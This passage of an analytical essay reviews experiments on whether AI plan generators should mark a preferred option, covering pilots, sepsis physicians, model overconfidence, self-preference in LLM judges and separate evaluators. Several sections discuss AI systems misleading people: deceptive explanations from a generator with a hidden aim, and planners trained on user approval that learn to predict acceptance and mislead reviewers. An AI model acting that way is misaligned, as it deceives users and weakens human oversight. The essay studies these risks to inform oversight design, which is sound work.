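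Choosing among plans is more like screening proposals than like diagnosing moles. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, and asked 228 people to screen 48 entries in a health contest. Some people worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. On criteria that called for personal judgment, people followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without one. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

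*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the extra compliance did not lead to better choices. Both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but those shown rationales did no better than those shown bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. People who saw rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, apparently because they read the explanation instead of checking the entry.

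*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. A generator with a hidden aim might therefore sway users more by marking an option and explaining the choice than by marking it alone.

Not every study finds that explanations increase compliance. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices with 400 participants, found that adding a rationale didn't measurably change how close people's choices were to the recommended portfolio. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small test of a planning tool for hospital shifts, found that participants liked the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted about as much advice as before.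 In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of people following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share correcting wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance.

Opponents of marks should use this research carefully, because most of it compares a bare recommendation with an explained one. The MIT Solve screeners who saw bare recommendations did better than those who saw none. These findings are a reason to distrust a persuasive paragraph under the label, but if anything they support using the label on its own.

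### Choices that turn on values

The running example assumes that exactly one plan is best. In many real choices, there is no best plan until someone decides what matters.

Suppose that splitting the database table scores 9 out of 10 for the durability of the repair and 4 for how soon the site will be fast again, while adding indexes scores 5 and 9. Splitting the table scores higher overall only if durability counts for more than about 56% of the total. An agent that marks splitting the table as preferred has in effect given durability more than that weight, and the programmer can't see the weight in the label.

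A programmer who knows her priorities can notice the mismatch and ignore the mark, but this is harder for someone who hasn't settled them, because people often discover what they care about by comparing options. She may realise only while reading the archive plan that she would hate to lose quick access to last year's orders. If the mark stops her from reading that far, she never finds out, and nobody could tell from the outcome that she would have chosen differently. Error counts like those in the first table can't capture this loss, because counting errors requires a correct answer.

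People may not be wary of AI advice on questions that call for personal judgment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral matters, cites mixed evidence from earlier work. People can be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but AI advice has influenced their moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent. In the MIT Solve experiment, the extra influence of the written rationales appeared on the criteria that required personal judgment.

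Instead of recommending an option, a plan generator could give evidence for and against each one and leave the choice to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach, called *evaluative AI*, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026) offers some support for it. In the latter's experiment, explanations that defended the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment used questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show that two-sided arguments help people work out their values, though they plausibly might.

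*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* concedes that this approach asks more effort of people and that they may prefer a simple recommendation. Supporters of marking can also argue that the programmer may already have told the generator her priorities. If she has said that the company will replace the whole system next year, a mark on the quick repair reflects her values and saves her some work. And if one plan is slower, more expensive and less durable than another, no sensible priorities would favor it. The argument from values is therefore strongest when the options involve a real tradeoff and the decision-maker hasn't said how she would make it.

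### Shared errors and lost skill

Marking a preferred option may help an individual programmer but harm the profession. Suppose a hundred programmers, each on a different team, face the same database problem and see the same ranking from the same generator. Suppose also that their own errors are independent.

If a hundred teams choose without marks, about 60 pick the best plan and about 20 pick each of the others. The exact numbers vary a little, but the most popular plan is almost certain to be the best one. If the plans are marked, and 70% of teams again adopt the marked plan without examining it, the average number choosing the best plan rises to 74. But the result now depends on whether the generator marks the right plan. When it does, about 88 teams choose the best plan. When it doesn't, about 18 do, and about 76 choose the same wrong plan.

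Anyone who later looks at other teams' choices can then draw the wrong lesson. Seventy-six teams using one design looks like a strong endorsement, although most of them only repeated a single opinion. In what economists call an *information cascade*, people set aside their own evidence and follow earlier choices, so later choices add no new information. A cascade can start without AI, but a common mark starts it with many teams already choosing the same option.

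In the conference paper on the MIT Solve experiment, the researchers warn that recommendations that come with explanations may lead people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. If many screeners used the same model, they could all reject the same ideas.

One reply is that real teams have different databases and may use different generators, so they wouldn't all get the same ranking. People also copied mistakes from textbooks and senior colleagues long before coding agents existed. A single company has little reason to accept worse decisions for the sake of variety across the industry, so the argument applies more to regulators and tool makers than to the programmer. And hiding the marks restores only some of the variety if every team still chooses from the same three plans.

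The other long-term worry is that people will lose the ability to judge plans at all. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that rules such as the EU's AI Act depend on a human staying in control. It argues that people need practice to stay competent in that role, and that AI systems are now taking over that practice.

The article is an argument, not a study, so it can't establish how fast the decline would be or how much of it a mark would cause. The experiment on moles doesn't establish this either. Xu and colleagues found that the participants who deferred most to the AI had been less accurate beforehand, at 65.8% against 72.5% for the others, so the gap doesn't show that deferring weakened their judgment.

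In the running example, suppose years of accepting marks reduce the programmer's own accuracy from 60% to 45%. Her accuracy with the mark falls only from 74% to about 70%, so the change is easy to miss. But if the company then hides the mark to get its independent check back, only a quarter of her disagreements with the generator point to a real error, down from a third. The company would have more false alarms to investigate and would catch fewer errors.

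Some loss of skill is harmless, as few people miss doing long division by hand. The mark may also not be the main cause of the loss. A programmer who only chooses among finished plans gets little practice in designing them, whether or not one is marked. A company that wants her to keep using her own judgment could hide the mark in one choice out of five and still record the ranking each time. In the running example, that would lower her accuracy from 74% to about 71%, raise the share of flagged errors from 24% to about 35%, and show the company how well she chooses on her own.

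## What experiments find when a recommendation is added or removed

Supporters of marking a preferred option expect people to follow good recommendations, while opponents expect the mark to make people overlook bad ones. Researchers can test both expectations by showing a recommendation to only some people and making it wrong some of the time.

Crocoll and Coury ran an early experiment of this kind in 1990. They compared status information, which describes the situation, with a recommendation for what to do about it. Participants got one, both or neither.

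### Thirty pilots and three ways to find a route

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots rerouted simulated flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged about 9,300 hours of commercial flying. NASA and the US aviation regulator funded the study, and the journal *Human Factors* published a version of it as *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994).

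Every pilot had a map of current and forecast weather and could draw a route by clicking on waypoints, the fixed points that flight paths connect. The software then calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. Ten pilots had only these drawing tools. Ten others could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that stayed within them. For the last ten, the software proposed a route as soon as a case opened, based on its strictest setting of no turbulence and no rain. They could accept it, keep the original route or use the other tools to make their own. All three groups had the same weather data and worked through the same four cases in the same order.

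| Case | What the row counts, out of ten pilots | Drawing only | Route on request | Route proposed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Chose the software's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, the software's route passed safely north of a line of thunderstorms. Of the ten pilots who had to draw their own route, two chose that route and six went further north. To draw a route, they had to zoom in on a waypoint where the direct path ran close to the forecast storm, and several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who got a route from the software viewed it on the national map and thought it looked fine. Neither choice was a mistake, but drawing the route made pilots consider a risk that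 the finished route gave them no particular reason to consider.

The second case favoured the software. A flight from Oakland could pass north or south of a storm. The two detours were about equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one headwinds. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. None of the pilots who received a route at the start went south, and the difference between the three groups was statistically significant.

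Smith and colleagues chose the third case, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the software's opening suggestion was poor. The software treated the forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe storms that could easily have merged. A better route ran further west. Four pilots who were given the eastern route at the start accepted it, compared with one who chose it using only drawing tools. The study's headline claim that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan is based on this comparison.

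Four against one is a small difference on which to base such a claim, and Smith and colleagues report no significance test for it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a gap at least this wide would appear about 30% of the time even if the two designs had the same effect. What the pilots said aloud while they worked is more persuasive evidence.

Those recordings suggest that people can keep looking at alternatives after they receive a suggestion. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who received a route at the start examined routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those who only drew routes. Several of the nine worked out a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then accepted the eastern route without examining it as closely. One told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer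 to go west.

The pilots did compare the options, but they went back to the suggestion when they found a flaw in the alternative. Something similar could easily happen when a plan generator marks a preferred option. Every database design has a drawback, so a programmer may find one in each unmarked plan and return to the marked plan without having looked for its drawbacks. For this reason, Smith and colleagues dislike the label "overreliance", which they think describes the outcome without explaining it.

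Pilots who had to plan the route themselves sometimes chose badly too. The one pilot who drew the poor eastern route chose it one waypoint at a time and never compared going east with going west. Another drew a detour all the way round the eastern side of the weather that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

The fourth case had no clearly right answer. There was a single storm near Dallas, and the software suggested passing north of it, which was quicker. Pilots usually prefer to pass upwind of a storm, which in this case meant going south and using about 2% more fuel. Seven of the participants who received the northern suggestion took that route, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the suggestion affected whether participants chose to use more fuel for extra safety. Opponents of marking worry about this kind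 of influence, and counting errors would not detect it.

The ten pilots who received a route at the start got both a recommendation and a finished plan that they would otherwise have had to find, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Their success in the second case may have come from simply seeing the northern route on the screen, and a tool that showed one northern and one southern route without marking either as preferred might have worked as well. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar, but warn that pilots might then consider only the listed routes.

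In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They wanted to know when the software's suggestions helped a planner, when they did harm, and how they changed the planner's reasoning.

### The step from information to action

A later flight simulator experiment separated information from advice more clearly. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display that told them how to respond, and nine had neither. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the system was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with none. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display, and also when the type of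 icing was unfamiliar.

The result supports both sides of the debate about marking. The displays were worth having when accurate, but wrong status information also did harm, so removing the advice wouldn't have removed the danger. Likewise, a one-line description that understates the drawbacks of splitting a table could mislead a programmer even if no option is marked as preferred.

Pooled results from 18 experiments on automation, including Crocoll and Coury's, show a similar tradeoff. For each experiment, Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of systems by performance matches their ranking by how much of the work they do for the person. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match exactly. In the 16 experiments that measured performance while the automation worked properly, tau averaged 0.51, so more automation usually went with better results.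 In the nine that measured how well people took over when the automation broke down, tau averaged −0.34, so more automation tended to go with worse results.

Six of the 18 experiments compared systems that only gather and analyse information with systems that also select an action. The tradeoff was steeper in these six, at 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for takeovers. Adding "(Recommended)" to a list of plans likewise moves a system from analysing information to selecting an action.

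These figures are less decisive than they look. Tau measures the order of the results, not their size, so −0.90 could describe a consistent but small loss. A takeover also differs from a bad recommendation because the person usually knows that the system has stopped working, while a programmer gets no such warning when the wrong option is marked.

A third set of results in the same pool is closer to her problem. Eleven experiments measured how well people understood what was going on, sometimes by counting how often they followed wrong advice. Five found that people did worse with more automation, four found no difference, and two found that people did better. The average effect was negative but weak, so this research doesn't prove that recommendations keep people from noticing errors.

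### Better choices with weaker checking

The experiments so far mostly compared whole systems. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle, such as a drone, for each of a series of missions. One group saw no additional information about the vehicles, another saw a medium amount and a third saw a large amount. Everyone did the task both with and without a recommended vehicle. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

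With recommendations, people chose the right vehicle more often, decided faster and found the system easier to use, but they became worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information. Opponents of marking predict this combination of effects.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people need only the evidence. Extra information sped up decisions and lowered the workload that participants reported, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their choices only when a recommendation accompanied it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* suggests that people without recommendations examined the extra information more closely, perhaps because they expected to get more out of it. They were better at spotting bad information, but this close reading didn't lead them to choose the right vehicle significantly more often.

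Which result matters more depends on whether anyone will act on the person's doubts. The experiment measured both abilities but didn't test them in a review process, so it doesn't show which arrangement would produce the best final decisions.

### Physicians who improved on bad advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It examines how intensive care physicians use AI advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, and too much fluid can fill the lungs.

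The AI system searched hospital records for the 100 most similar earlier cases and recommended whichever of twelve treatment plans had the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original clinicians had done. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case where a physician would most want help, such as when the plausible treatments differed widely.

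Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately took such cases into their experiment. They analysed responses from 228 US critical care physicians, each of whom treated between four and six patients on paper and chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each. The researchers randomly assigned every physician to one kind of advice:

- A single recommended treatment, introduced as one "you may want to consider".
- Two or three "options to consider", which were the treatments with the lowest predicted risk.
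- One to three "options to avoid", which had the highest predicted risk.

Each physician also treated one randomly selected patient without advice. A panel of five sepsis specialists, who saw none of the AI's output, had already rated every treatment from 1 to 7. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. The researchers also estimated how often physicians would have chosen optimally if they had always followed the advice.

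| Advice | Optimal choices | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also scored highest of any group, which the researchers hadn't expected because earlier work had suggested that less prescriptive advice would leave physicians freer to reason for themselves.

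However, the only statistically significant difference between the groups was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid. The gap of about nine points between the recommended treatment and no advice could be chance (p = 0.077), as could the gap between the recommended treatment and the options to consider (p = 0.14). The main analysis also differs from the preregistered one, which used the full seven-point ratings and found the same single significant difference, but only just (p = 0.049). The trial therefore doesn't establish that adding a recommendation improves decisions, though it gives a reason to doubt that adding a poor one must make them worse.

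It also doesn't compare an unmarked list with the same list when one option is marked, which is the comparison that matters for a plan generator. The options to consider were the model's top picks and always included the single recommended treatment, so both groups saw treatments that the system favoured from the larger number available. In that respect the options to consider resemble a coding agent's list without a label. No group saw several options with one marked, as the programmer does.

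#### How they changed the advice

To explain the result, Sivaraman and colleagues laid the treatments out on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They then counted how often physicians chose the recommended square, a neighbouring square or something else.

Physicians given a recommendation chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, while without advice they would have chosen it 8.0% of the time. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which suggests that some physicians followed the system too readily. Physicians chose a neighbouring treatment less often with good advice than they did unaided (21.3% compared with 48.7%) and more often with poor advice (38.8% compared with 25.5%), although the increase could be due to chance. The difference between these two changes was highly significant.

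Treatments close to the AI's recommendation were often very good. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a treatment close to it were far more likely to reach an optimal one than physicians who chose something further away. One patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, dangerously low blood pressure and some signs of fluid in her lungs. The share of physicians who chose to try some fluid first, and add a vasopressor only if her blood pressure didn't respond, rose by 24 percentage points after they saw the recommendation. The AI couldn't have recommended this, because none of its twelve plans depended on how the patient responded.

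Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. They think an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move towards the advice without fully accepting it. Physicians shown the single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that they took more time because it felt as if someone was judging the decision.

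Another possible explanation is that physicians moved part of the way towards whatever the system recommended, as people often do when they hear a number before making an estimate. If the best treatments were next to the poor recommendations, this habit would have produced good choices without any deeper thought about the patient. The analysis of neighbouring treatments can't separate these explanations, because it covers only six patients and the researchers added it after collecting the data. With other patients, moving partway towards bad advice might have led to worse choices.

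Two or three suggestions didn't bring the same benefit. Physicians shown options to consider moved towards those treatments whether they were good or poor. When the list was poor, they chose from it 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. Opposing suggestions with similar confidence frustrated some physicians. Warnings could also mislead them. When the options to avoid included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

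If a plan generator selects three plans and removes the label from the preferred one, it still influences the person's choice, and it may leave her with several plans to puzzle over instead of one to test. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the single recommendation worked best because it was simple, which let physicians spend their effort on the patient.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the vehicle experiment, the same people made better choices but were worse at detecting errors, so a researcher who measured only choices would report a clear success, and one who measured only error detection would report a clear failure. The pilots' results also vary by case, with the automatic suggestion looking helpful in the second case and harmful in the third.

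How often each kind of case occurs depends on the system's reliability. In an experiment, the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, and they usually include enough errors to study. A tool in daily use may be wrong more or less often. Suppose an airline has 100 flights to reroute, of which 99 resemble the second case and one resembles the third. If the counts from the flight-planning study held exactly, the automatic suggestion would save about 40 flights eight minutes each, or about five hours in total. It would also add a 30% chance that one more crew flies between two severe storms. Whether the time saved justifies the added risk depends on how dangerous the storms are, and an average over the 100 flights would hide that tradeoff.

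Reliability can't explain the sepsis results, though, because the physicians who received advice had the highest score even though it was poor more often than not. Their expertise may have helped. Over 90% had worked in intensive care for more than five years, and they could tell that something was wrong with a recommendation. But the airline pilots were experts too, and four of ten accepted a route that a little more thought about the weather should have ruled out. Smith and colleagues saw no apparent relationship between a pilot's flying experience and performance in the study.

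Familiarity with the particular problem may protect people from wrong advice, but years in the profession don't guarantee that familiarity. Wrong advice in the icing simulator did more damage when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The pilots in the flight-planning study knew storms well, but they had learned the planning software that same day, and a few confused its forecast map with its map of current weather. A programmer with twenty years of experience may be in a similar position on her first day with a new company's database.

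Time pressure probably matters as well, but these experiments provide little evidence about it because the researchers mainly compared displays, not deadlines. A pilot on an icy approach has to act almost at once and may have no chance to check a command. The physicians typically took 106 seconds per patient, with nobody deteriorating in front of them. Extra time lets people question a recommendation, but they also need a reason to do so. The pilots who chose the poor eastern route did so despite having much longer, roughly an hour and a half for four cases.

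The sepsis trial differs from the others most clearly in that a person could fix bad advice by changing part of it. A physician who received a poor recommendation could keep the part about fluids and change the part about vasopressors, and the resulting treatment was often excellent. Someone choosing a vehicle had to take the recommended one or pick another. In the storm case, the better route was on the opposite side of the storm, so no small change to the eastern route would have reached it.

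Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, offer some support for this view. They observed intensive care teams at work and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with several kinds of AI information. Some kinds helped the physicians resolve a contradiction in the evidence, for example, while others led them to consider an alternative or to prefer one plan. Someone who uses a recommendation this way may choose a plan the system never proposed, and an experiment that records only "followed" or "rejected" would miss this effect.

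Database plans fall somewhere between treatments and routes. Splitting a table and moving old records into an archive are different designs, so a programmer who starts on the wrong one can't reach the other by small adjustments. But she could modify either design, for example by adding an index to the split table or keeping last year's orders out of the archive. If the coding agent lets her reply with a change like that, she can use part of a bad recommendation. If it only lets her choose option one, two or three, she has to reject the wrongly marked plan entirely or accept it with its faults.

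## Whose ranking to show: the planner's own or a separate evaluator's

In the experiments on pilots and physicians, the researchers chose where the advice came from. A coding agent that prints "(Recommended)" beside one of three plans wrote all three itself, so the value of the mark depends on how well a language model can judge its own plans. A developer who doubts that ability could keep the mark and have a different system decide where it goes.

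### How well a planner judges its own plans

Judging plans can mean estimating how likely each one is to work, or ranking them from best to worst. A model's estimates are *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the plans it gives a 70% chance of working do work. A model with poorly calibrated estimates can still rank plans correctly. For instance, if it overestimates every plan's chance by 30 points, the order stays the same.

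Recent models are mostly too confident about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three coding models attempt 100 software problems, then asked another agent built on the same model whether each patch worked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy in agents that answer questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved mathematical conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, then try to settle them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether newer models can name the author of a text.

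| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, software patches | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software patches | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software patches | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering questions | about 98% | about 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, naming an author | 23% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, naming an author | 15% | 17% |

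The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compared successive models and found that Claude models had become steadily less overconfident. Some models also improved after seeing which of their earlier attempts had failed, but none stopped being overconfident entirely.

Models seem to be better at ordering. If you take one conjecture that GPT-5.6 solved and one that it didn't, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more included 4 of its 9 solutions. With only nine solutions, though, these figures are rough. Those were also different problems, whereas a planner has to order several solutions to the same problem, which may be harder. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models trained to predict their failures in text-based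 games learned which tasks they would fail but not which attempts.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran the closest test to ranking plans. They collected 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, then had a model score the log of every attempt and pick the best. When GLM-5.2, a large open model, chose among its own attempts, it closed 74% of the gap between picking at random and picking perfectly, and 52% on a harder set of tasks. But the logs showed what happened when the agent ran its commands. An agent ranking three database plans has no such results to use, because nobody has carried out any of the plans.

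These results make a bare label easier to defend than a number. In the earlier calculation, a score helped the programmer only because it correctly identified the clear cases, which it can't do if the model gives nearly every answer a score of 98%.

### When the list includes someone else's plan

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four developers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did on average. The mean gap was 1.22 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was almost three. Removing the written criteria made little difference. Showing the models' names slightly reduced their preference for their own answers, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard.

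A model that ranks its own answers highly may still be right. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other models also rated Claude's answers best overall. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished checking the rankings against physicians' opinions, so the study doesn't establish whether the model that wrote an answer or the other models judged it more accurately.

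Much of the self-preference that earlier studies measured may have little to do with authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced a model's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges, most of them older models, still often voted for the substitute, which suggests they were unsure on hard questions. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, on average.

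When a coding agent ranks three plans that it wrote itself, a general preference for its own work can't bias the ranking. But it can if the programmer adds a fourth plan, either their own or one from a rival company's agent, so the agent is then a poor choice of judge.

The preference can also inflate an agent's confidence in all three plans. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models identical answers, framed sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. A developer can easily make use of this by presenting the plans to the model as if the user had written them.

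### Marks that predict what the user will accept

Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings or comparisons of their answers, so the models give more of the kinds of answer people liked. If training rewards a planner whenever a user accepts the option it marked, the mark can become a prediction of what the user will accept.

Suppose the programmer again adopts the marked plan unexamined in 70% of cases. If an agent marks the plan most likely to be best, she accepts its mark about 86% of the time. If a second agent has learned to predict perfectly which plan she would choose unaided, and marks that one, she accepts its mark every time. Training on acceptance therefore favours the second agent, although she is right only 60% of the time with it, compared with 74% with the first. She may also feel more confident with the second agent, because its marks keep matching her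 own choices.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. One cause, suggested by earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, is that the reward models that stand in for human raters during training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

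Developers could reward the planner for how its plans turn out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded agents in text games for stating confidence that matched their results. Their stated confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and the training didn't make them worse at their tasks. But text games end quickly. A database migration may take months to show its faults, while the software can record within seconds whether the programmer accepted the plan.

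### Giving the ranking to a separate evaluator

Drexler's open agency already treats proposing plans and comparing them as separate roles. For the database, a separate evaluator could work like this:

1. The programmer states the goal, and she or her company fixes the criteria and their weights. The criteria might be the risk of losing data, the time needed and the speed of the site afterwards.
2. The plan generator submits its plans without a ranking. The software puts them into a common format and shuffles them.
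3. An evaluator that wrote none of the plans scores each one against each criterion and cites its evidence.
4. The software combines the scores using the agreed weights.
5. The programmer sees the result with its source, for example "Ranked first by a separate model, mainly because it is easy to undo".

Fixing the weights first keeps the evaluator from favoring durability over speed without disclosing it. The common format limits the influence of style and length. In the physicians' experiment, Ansari and colleagues found that answers ranked 1.31 places higher with each doubling in length. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models judge selections from a shared pool of story constraints. Self-preference disappeared when the selections carried no names. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised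 its scores, and labelling it as another model's lowered them, even when the label was false. Hiding the names is therefore worth doing, but it may achieve little unless the software also hides the style.

The evaluator's instructions also affect its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch worked. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed patch an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that the program would still leave out the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, which improves calibration but not the ranking. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

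A separate evaluator can rank the options without having committed to one. This matters because *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. Using a separate evaluator also takes direct control of the mark away from a misaligned planner, although the planner still writes the list. Separation doesn't help if the evaluator's developers trained it on user approval, because its ranking may then also predict what the programmer will accept.

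Whether a separate evaluator judges better than the planner depends on which model is used. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and check solutions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own work. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. But Suvarna and colleagues also had two small models choose among GLM-5.2's attempts, and these closed only 31% and 32% of the gap, compared with 74% when GLM-5.2 chose. A developer who uses a small, cheap model as the evaluator may therefore get a worse ranking than the planner would have given.

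A separate evaluator also has to be better to be worth using as planners improve. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared an outside checker with a simple vote among a model's own answers to questions about videos. On one set of questions, the checker scored 87.2% and the vote scored 79.2%. On another, where the vote scored 91%, the checker scored about three points lower.

### When the evaluator makes the same mistake

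In the running example, suppose the evaluator is right 80% of the time, like the planner, and picks each wrong plan 10% of the time. If the programmer sees only the evaluator's pick and follows it, she does exactly as well as if she followed the planner's, so the evaluator helps her only if she can compare the two picks.

The planner makes 20 errors in 100 cases. An evaluator whose errors are independent backs 2 of them, while one that repeats the planner's error 60% of the time backs 12. The second evaluator is assumed to still be right 80% of the time overall, and to find the best plan whenever it doesn't repeat the planner's error. The last row repeats the programmer's own check from an unmarked list for comparison. The last column again assumes that trials settle every disagreement.

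| Who checks the planner | Backs its wrong choice, per 100 cases | Planner's errors flagged | Disagreements per 100 cases | Planner is right when they agree | Final choice is best, after trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 2 | 18 of 20 | 34 | 97% | 98% |
| Evaluator that repeats 60% of errors | 12 | 8 of 20 | 16 | 86% | 88% |
| Programmer, without a mark | 4 | 16 of 20 | 48 | 92% | 96% |

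The programmer is much less accurate than either evaluator, but she catches twice as many of the planner's errors as the evaluator that shares those errors. She also raises more false alarms, so her check takes 48 trials instead of 16. A company that replaces her check with a second AI system could therefore have worse oversight even if that system is more accurate than she is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. This figure can't be used directly to check whether the 60% in the example is realistic, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The example's 60% is a share of all cases in which the planner is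 wrong, including those that the evaluator gets right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) provide a closer match in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. At an error rate of 8%, this implies that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The match isn't perfect, because two judges who are both wrong about a pair must agree, whereas with three plans they could pick different wrong ones.

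Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average error correlation. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because the leading models shared about as many errors across companies as Google's Gemini models shared with one another. The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but those were much less accurate.

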